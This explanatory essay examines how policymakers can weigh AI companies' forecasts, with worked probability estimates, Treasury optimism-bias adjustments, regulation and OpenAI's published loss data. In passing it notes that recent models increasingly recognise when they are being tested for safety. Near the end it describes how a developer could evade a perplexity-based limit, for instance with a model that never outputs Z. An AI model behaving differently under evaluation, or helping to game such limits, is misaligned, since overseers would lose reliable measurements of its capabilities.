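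A company can also be wrong about its own sales. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections. So OpenAI apparently overestimated its sales in a year when outsiders underestimated the combined sales of the two leading companies.

### Amodei's 90 percent

The most disputed of the dated forecasts, saved by Daring Fireball, is one Amodei made on 10 March 2025. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it.

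He did not specify whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's software, he was plainly wrong. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) puts AI's share at 51.9 percent in the spring of 2026, about nine months after his deadline, up from 27.4 percent one quarter earlier. Those figures rest on developers' own estimates at more than 400 companies. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) used software trained to recognise AI's work in over 30 million contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub. It estimates that AI writes 29 percent of American functions in the programming language Python, though a journal article's data are usually some months old. RedMonk looked at 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and could confirm AI authorship for less than 1 percent of the code. That is a minimum, because AI's contributions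 often leave no trace.

The most charitable interpretation of Amodei's forecast is that he meant only Anthropic's own code. In October 2025, seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that engineers added to the company's shared software. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Including throwaway scripts would bring the company's total closer to 90 percent, but few people would have understood Amodei to be counting those.

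By then Amodei had told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research is more troubled by these statements than by the missed deadline, and recommends trusting the company's precise written figures over its chief executive's remarks.

Later figures bear that out. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, put AI's share of the company's code at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). The company's product page, *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, gives 70 to 90 percent, but counts code written with AI's "assistance", a looser test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 percent by May 2026. The Decoder reported that figure under a headline that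 said over 90 percent.

The forecast did not come true on time, even at Anthropic, but within 14 months the company had reached most of the predicted share, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A sceptic who dismissed the forecast in March 2025 would have been further from the truth than Amodei was. The second half of his forecast cannot be proved wrong, because he said only that it "may" happen.

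Redwood Research also shows how to score a forecast more finely than as right or wrong. It interprets Amodei's forecast of three to six months as a 65 percent chance of success within six months, leaving a 35 percent chance of failure. Someone who had given failure a 70 percent chance would have assigned twice as much probability to what happened, which forecasters call a gain of one bit. The review's author claims to have gained slightly more than one bit over Amodei, a clear but not overwhelming win.

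Amodei later called the 90 percent figure a "very weak criterion" in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers. His complaint was reasonable, because he had said in the original talk that human programmers would still have to decide what to build and would become more productive at first.

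### More code and more work done

Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer probably overstates how much more its staff get done. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's technical report on its Mythos model puts the overall gain in research and development "well short of" a doubling.

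All three figures could be right. METR suggests that AI may write longer code to do the same job, or that it may mostly speed up the writing of code that nobody would have bothered with before and that is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much. Researchers may also produce code for fun that doesn't help their research. A company trying to impress investors could quote the eight, and a critic could quote the last figure.

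### Other dated claims by AI leaders

Musk wrongly forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed too, but it looks more late than wrong, since by mid-2026 engineers at Anthropic were giving agents hours of work at a time.

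In June 2025, Altman forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights. OpenAI's solution of the fluid-flow problem fulfils that forecast on any reasonable reading. Because he ran OpenAI, Altman knew more than most people about what was coming and could direct money towards it.

Other forecasts are still open. Amodei said in the same March 2025 talk that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or maybe four years, and put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. The longest of those periods ends in March 2029. Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60 percent chance of an AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028. If that doesn't happen, it won't prove Clark wrong, because events with a 60 percent chance fail to happen fairly often. Judging his accuracy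 would require many such forecasts.

### Jobs, growth and medicine

Nearly all of the AI forecasts that have come true concern what the models can do or how much money the companies make. The deadlines for most of the claims about everyone else's lives have not yet passed. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. He also forecast a century of progress in biology, but only in the five to ten years after powerful AI exists.

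So far AI has had no large effect on total employment or economic growth. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected this. The lack of a large effect is some evidence against predictions of an immediate upheaval, but almost none against forecasts for 2030.

These claims seem likely to do worse than the ones about test scores. Test scores improve as soon as a developer releases a better model, but a new drug has to go through years of trials, and a company that wants to replace its clerks has to reorganise its offices first. There are already signs of this problem in programming, where AI has gone furthest. A study that AI Forecast Ledger cites from Ars Technica found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough.

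### Why one discount does not fit every technology

Someone who had studied only nuclear power might reasonably have multiplied every corporate estimate by three. This would have worked quite well for Amodei's forecast about code, changing three to six months to nine to 18 months. It would have failed badly for Altman's forecast about new insights, moving it from the end of 2026 to early 2030.

Adjusting forecasts for the delays seen in recent AI would not make them reliable in other fields. By Todd's rule of thumb, the slowest of AI leaders' forecasts to come true take about three times as long as promised. Tripling Musk's timeline for a million robotaxis would have moved the date to the spring of 2024, when Tesla had none in service.

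Ignoring company forecasts altogether would also have been risky. In mathematics, the obvious alternative was the survey of AI researchers. Anyone who dismissed Schmidt as a salesman in 2025 and trusted the survey's median forecast would have expected AI to solve its first Millennium problem 28 years later than it did.

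## How policymakers can weigh a company's forecast

No single discount works for every technology, so an official who has to act on a company's forecast needs to work one out for the case at hand. One way to do so has six steps:

1. Write down what would make the claim true or false, and by when.
2. Take a prior from similar past cases.
3. Ask which way the speaker's interest points.
4. Estimate how much more likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false.
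5. Add evidence from other people.
6. Change the inputs and see how far the answer moves.

Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for slower progress contains a good claim to try this on: "AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years".

### What would settle the claim

Nobody can prove this sentence wrong as it stands, because something that "could" happen may also not happen. An official has to replace "could" with a probability.

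The newer version of the forecast has clearer dates than Amodei's 2024 essay, in which the five to ten years began only when powerful AI arrived. Counted from September 2026, "the next 5–10 years" end between September 2031 and September 2036, so people can check the newer version, but it's also harder to fulfil.

"Cure" could mean that a treatment exists or, more strictly, that the disease has nearly disappeared. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with antibiotics since the middle of the last century, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. Amodei used the stricter meaning for cancer in 2024, when he suggested that deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 percent or more. The looser meaning is fairer to an AI company, because it cannot build the clinics needed to deliver a treatment.

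A workable test might start with the 20 currently incurable diseases that cause the most death and disability. A disease would count as cured if, by 30 September 2036, a major drug regulator has approved a treatment that prevents it or permanently removes it in at least 80 percent of patients. "Most" would mean at least 11 of the 20. The test would count cures whether or not AI deserves the credit, which favours Amodei but avoids an endless argument. Different numbers would work about as well, as long as people choose them now.

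### Reference classes and the Treasury's percentages

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, drew on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to develop reference class forecasting, a way for governments to forecast from similar past cases. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) divides the method into five steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar projects, records how they turned out, makes an intuitive estimate for the new one, works out how reliable such estimates have been, and moves the estimate towards the class average, by more if such estimates have been less reliable.

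Suppose a team expects a railway to cost £3 billion, and similar railways have cost £5 billion on average. If past estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with the actual costs, the forecaster moves the team's estimate halfway towards the average, to £4 billion. If the correlation was zero, the team's estimate has no predictive value and the forecaster uses £5 billion.

Reference class forecasting counters both honest optimism and deliberate understatement of costs, because it relies on the results of similar past projects rather than the promoter's reasoning. But a promoter who is understating costs on purpose won't want to use it, so *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) suggests that governments make funding conditional on its use, as Britain and Denmark have done for transport projects.

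Britain now applies the idea to public spending in general. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for judging proposals, requires officials to raise estimated costs and durations and lower estimated benefits. They should base the adjustment on their own organisation's past errors. If they have no such record, they can use the percentages in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*.

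| Type of project | Added to capital cost | Added to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings, such as specialist hospitals | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering, such as most new roads | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment, software and "leading edge" projects | 10–200% | 10–54% |

Officials start with the higher figure and reduce it as they show they have dealt with particular risks. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital estimated at £100 million starts at £151 million. Choosing experienced builders, reusing a proven design and similar precautions bring that down to about £139 million, though the precautions themselves cost almost £1 million. The higher figure allows for the average overrun of past projects at an early stage of planning, not the worst case, so many projects will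 exceed it.

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg 2004) lets officials choose how much risk of going over budget to accept. Adding 40 percent to the estimated cost of a railway gives an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 57 percent gives a four in five chance. The figures are 15 and 32 percent for roads, and 23 and 55 percent for bridges and tunnels. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) lists organisations' interest in advancing their own projects as one possible cause of overruns. The added percentages, which are based on past overruns, may therefore partly correct for that self-interest.

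### Why AI strains the method

The Treasury's closest category to Amodei's forecast is probably "leading edge" projects. Adding 54 percent to his estimate of five to ten years gives roughly eight to 15 years. This range is too optimistic because the percentages come from completed projects. Unlike delayed railways, which usually open eventually, most experimental drugs never reach patients.

The Treasury's advisers also lacked the data to recommend percentage adjustments for shortfalls in benefits, and the benefits of AI are the main point in dispute. A later British study, *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, found that forecasts of benefits were also too optimistic, but it covered roads and railways.

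A forecaster also has to choose a reference class, and several are defensible for a new technology. AI leaders' recent forecasts about their own models have mostly come true within three times the promised period, which would put the cures 15 to 30 years away. The history of medicine suggests a much more pessimistic estimate. Speakers with a stake in the forecast will naturally prefer the class that helps their case, so an official should try more than one. The method can also miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent, as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* acknowledges, and a tenfold speed-up of biology would be such an outcome.

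For cures, drug trials are the most relevant class. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, estimated that 7.9 percent of the drugs that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 would win approval, and found that trials and approval took 10.5 years on average. At that speed, a drug first given to a volunteer on the day Amodei's essay was published would win approval in early 2037, after the deadline. To meet it, most of the cures would have to be in trials already or get through them unusually fast. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year, but millions of people were catching the disease, so researchers soon knew whether the vaccines worked. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait for the volunteers to age before they can tell whether it works.

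Medicine has also cured few major diseases in recent decades. The best example of a cure is for hepatitis C, where drugs that cure nearly everyone arrived about 25 years after scientists discovered the virus. A generous estimate is that medicine cures one disease of this importance every decade. At ten times that rate, the next decade would bring ten cures, one short of a majority of the 20.

Amodei's claim therefore requires a speed-up greater than his own tenfold figure, and that speed-up must start almost at once and include the trials. An illustrative prior probability for the claim is 2 percent, though a careful person could defend anything from 0.5 to 10 percent.

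### What Amodei's word adds

Amodei had an incentive to make the claim, since Anthropic was about to publish its prospectus when he repeated it. He also knows how much a cure would help the industry. In August, according to Webull, he blamed public scepticism on a "crisis of trust", admitted that AI companies had not yet delivered on their biggest promises, and said that what would work was "actually curing cancer".

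His warnings may carry a legal risk that his hopes do not. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

Amodei trained as a biologist and sees Anthropic's models before the public does, so he knows things that outsiders don't. But the main obstacles are in cells, patients and trials, where he has no private information. He would almost certainly make the claim if it were true, say with probability 0.95, and he would very likely still believe it and make it if it were false, say with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises the official's estimate from 2 percent to 2.4 percent. Both probabilities are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that make the ratio large, because he has been saying much the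 same since 2024.

The essay also contains a small reason for doubt. In it, Amodei asks for an extra year or two to work on safety. If that delayed medical research by the same amount, it would use up 10 to 40 percent of his five to ten years.

### Evidence from other people

AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, which supports the claim, but an official whose prior already reflects this progress should not count it again. The evidence from medicine itself is more limited. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's help, calls the drug rentosertib the most important clinical milestone so far. AI identified the drug's target and designed the molecule, and in 2025 Nature Medicine published a 12-week randomised trial in 71 patients with a deadly scarring of the lungs. Lung function improved in those on the highest dose, which is encouraging, but nobody was cured.

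Two commentators blame the slow progress on missing data but disagree about where it is missing. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* argues that AI succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins because biologists had already collected the data, but that there is "no Cancer Data Bank". Researchers would have to grow much of what they need "at the pace of natural aging". Fidji Simo is especially hopeful about cancer because decades of investment have produced large collections of genetic, imaging and clinical records. She thinks the gap is in complex chronic diseases, according to Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*. Her company is working to collect that data, so she also has a stake in the claim. If either is right, progress on some of the 20 diseases will be much slower than on others, which makes it harder to reach a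 majority within ten years.

Suppose that such rapid progress in AI is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and that such modest medical results are half as likely. Multiplying these two ratios gives 1.5, which brings the probability that the claim is true to about 3.5 percent. The table shows how this result changes with the inputs, which are all illustrative.

| Case | Prior | Ratio for Amodei's claim | Ratio for other evidence | Result |
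|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 2% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.5% |
| His claim is uninformative | 2% | 1 | 1.5 | 3% |
| His claim is very informative | 2% | 3 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Higher prior | 10% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 17% |
| Much better medical evidence | 2% | 1.2 | 5 | 11% |
| Every input sceptical | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25% |
| Every input hopeful | 10% | 3 | 5 | 63% |

Reaching a high estimate requires three generous assumptions. The official's opinion of Amodei matters less than the prior and the medical evidence, so a week with people who run clinical trials would be more useful than a week studying Amodei's motives.

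An official may not need to settle this claim. A much easier question is whether AI will produce so many promising drugs that the regulator needs more staff. The answer could well be yes even if only two of the 20 diseases are cured by 2036.

### Institutions that make claims checkable

The procedure takes the company's words as given, but governments and outside groups can also push companies towards statements that people can check.

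The simplest way to weigh a company's forecast is to test its product. METR regularly runs public models on tasks related to AI research. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Recent models are also better at recognizing when they are being tested for safety. And a test only measures what a model can do now, so it would catch a false claim about today's Claude but not one about 2036.

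Embedded evaluators can see more, including unreleased models and the training process. Amodei reports that they have begun work at Anthropic. Their task is to verify safety practices and commitments, not forecasts. But with the same access they could check facts that forecasts depend on, such as how much of the company's research is done by AI, and publish what they find if Anthropic let them.

State laws are starting to create a record of what goes wrong. Under California's SB 53, large developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, and Illinois's law will add annual independent audits. These reports should be most useful for judging the companies' warnings. If executives keep predicting rogue agents and several years of honest reporting show none, policymakers will have reason to doubt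 those predictions. However, California plans to give the public only anonymous summaries that combine the incidents.

Regulators can also punish false claims. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 between them for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 it settled, without imposing a fine, with Presto Automation, whose drive-through ordering system needed far more human help than the company had suggested.

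In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a group of AI cases, including one against DoNotPay, which had sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the order became final in February 2025. In a later case, the FTC alleged that Workado's detector of AI-written text, advertised as 98 percent accurate, was 53 percent accurate on ordinary text. The FTC finalised an order against the company in August 2025.

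In December 2025 the FTC cancelled one of its 2024 orders, against the writing tool Rytr, and cited the Trump administration's AI policy. That case was about a tool that could write fake reviews, so the cancellation doesn't show that the agency has given up on policing false claims about AI. But the penalties are small, and all of these cases concern what a product could do at the time. A regulator would struggle to prosecute a sincere forecast, and probably shouldn't try, because companies would stop making forecasts.

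Policymakers could judge forecasts better if companies entered them in a public register, each with a probability, a deadline and a test, and someone else scored them. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose an executive privately thinks a cure has a 30 percent chance. Saying 30 percent gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 60 percent gives 0.30. Executives always get the best expected score by stating their true estimate, but most have more to gain from a good headline. A government could change this by asking companies that want public money to register their forecasts first.

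Registers can also record harm. Chakravorti has compiled one with 103 entries on AI's risks, drawn from investigations, court proceedings, and media and technical reports. Chakravorti also wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" about costs to people other than its shareholders.

### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave outsiders measurements of how well the company's models predict unseen text after their first stage of training. The measure is perplexity, and a model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing between four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

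Pachocki wanted to support his forecast that AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, and his proposal that developers agree on limits to loss. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, so publishing them put the company at some disadvantage.

Two days later METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If loss was measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it.

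An anonymous forum writer, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a more mundane explanation than AI speeding up its own development. gw suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Cotra and Denain's figures cannot rule this out. Another year of data would help, because progress should slow once the backlog runs out unless AI is speeding up its own development.

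Others questioned the measure itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into pieces. He adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although almost three years separated them. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure.

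On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. One company's disclosure had led a rival to make its own, which a speech about the future probably would not have done.

Outsiders still could not repeat the measurements, because OpenAI's test sample is private code. They could assess OpenAI's interpretation for themselves, but they had to trust that it reported its numbers correctly. Evaluators embedded in the company could check those numbers.

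### The costs of the two errors

Believing a company too readily wastes money, as the utilities that ordered reactors in 1967 discovered. It can also entrench the company, if officials write rules for the future it describes and only a few large firms can meet them. Those rules are hard to undo because the firms that benefit will lobby to keep them. But officials who dismiss a company too readily ignore information that nobody else has. Staff at OpenAI, for example, could see the loss falling months before METR could analyse it.

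Whether acting on a false forecast costs more than ignoring a true one depends on the decision. Suppose a government could spend £200 million on extra capacity for clinical trials, which would be worth £2 billion if a wave of AI-designed drugs arrives and £100 million if it doesn't. Acting on a false forecast would lose £100 million, and ignoring a true one would forgo £1.8 billion. If *p* is the probability of the wave, the spending is worthwhile when *p* × 1,800 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 100, or when *p* is above about 5 percent. The Treasury calls this break-even point a switching value and requires officials to calculate it for the option they prefer.

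Suppose another minister wants to cut ordinary medical research because AI will soon make it unnecessary. The cut would save £100 million if that forecast is right and destroy research worth £900 million if it is wrong, so it makes sense only if the forecast has a more than 90 percent chance of being right. Someone who gives both forecasts a 30 percent chance should pay for the trials and refuse the cut, without having to decide whether to believe the AI companies in general.

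Officials may worry more about wasting money on a programme than about failing to start one that was needed, because auditors look for wasted spending and rarely consider what a government chose not to fund.

### Rules that wait for events

Policymakers can delay some decisions until more evidence is available. The government in the example could spend £5 million on plans and sites for the trial centres, and release the rest only if, say, 20 AI-designed drugs succeed in mid-stage trials within a year. People who believe the forecast can support this plan because it prepares for centres they expect to need soon, and sceptics can support it because they expect to lose only the £5 million. The Treasury's manual recommends considering this kind of flexibility for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse.

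Pachocki's proposal for AI development works in a similar way. Developers would commit not to train models beyond a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. If progress is about to accelerate sharply, the limit will soon stop them. If gw is right and the backlog runs out, they may not reach the limit for a long time, and it will be a small burden until then.

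A limit on AI development works only if it measures the right thing. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss. On a measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and the difference came mostly from o3's later training. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models the same. It would also encourage companies to put more effort into that later training, which has its own safety problems.

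Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on normal text would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better methods while the limit was in place, then advance suddenly once it was lifted. Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, still support limiting perplexity, preferably with a limit on new training methods and an independent body to judge compliance.

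A rule that takes effect only after the event would be useless against the worst dangers, such as the takeover of the internet that Amodei warned about. A government would have to require safeguards in response to something earlier, such as a model's results in a test of cyberattacks. To decide how early to act, it would still need a forecast of how quickly a model that passes the test could become one that carries out the attack, and that forecast would probably come from the companies.
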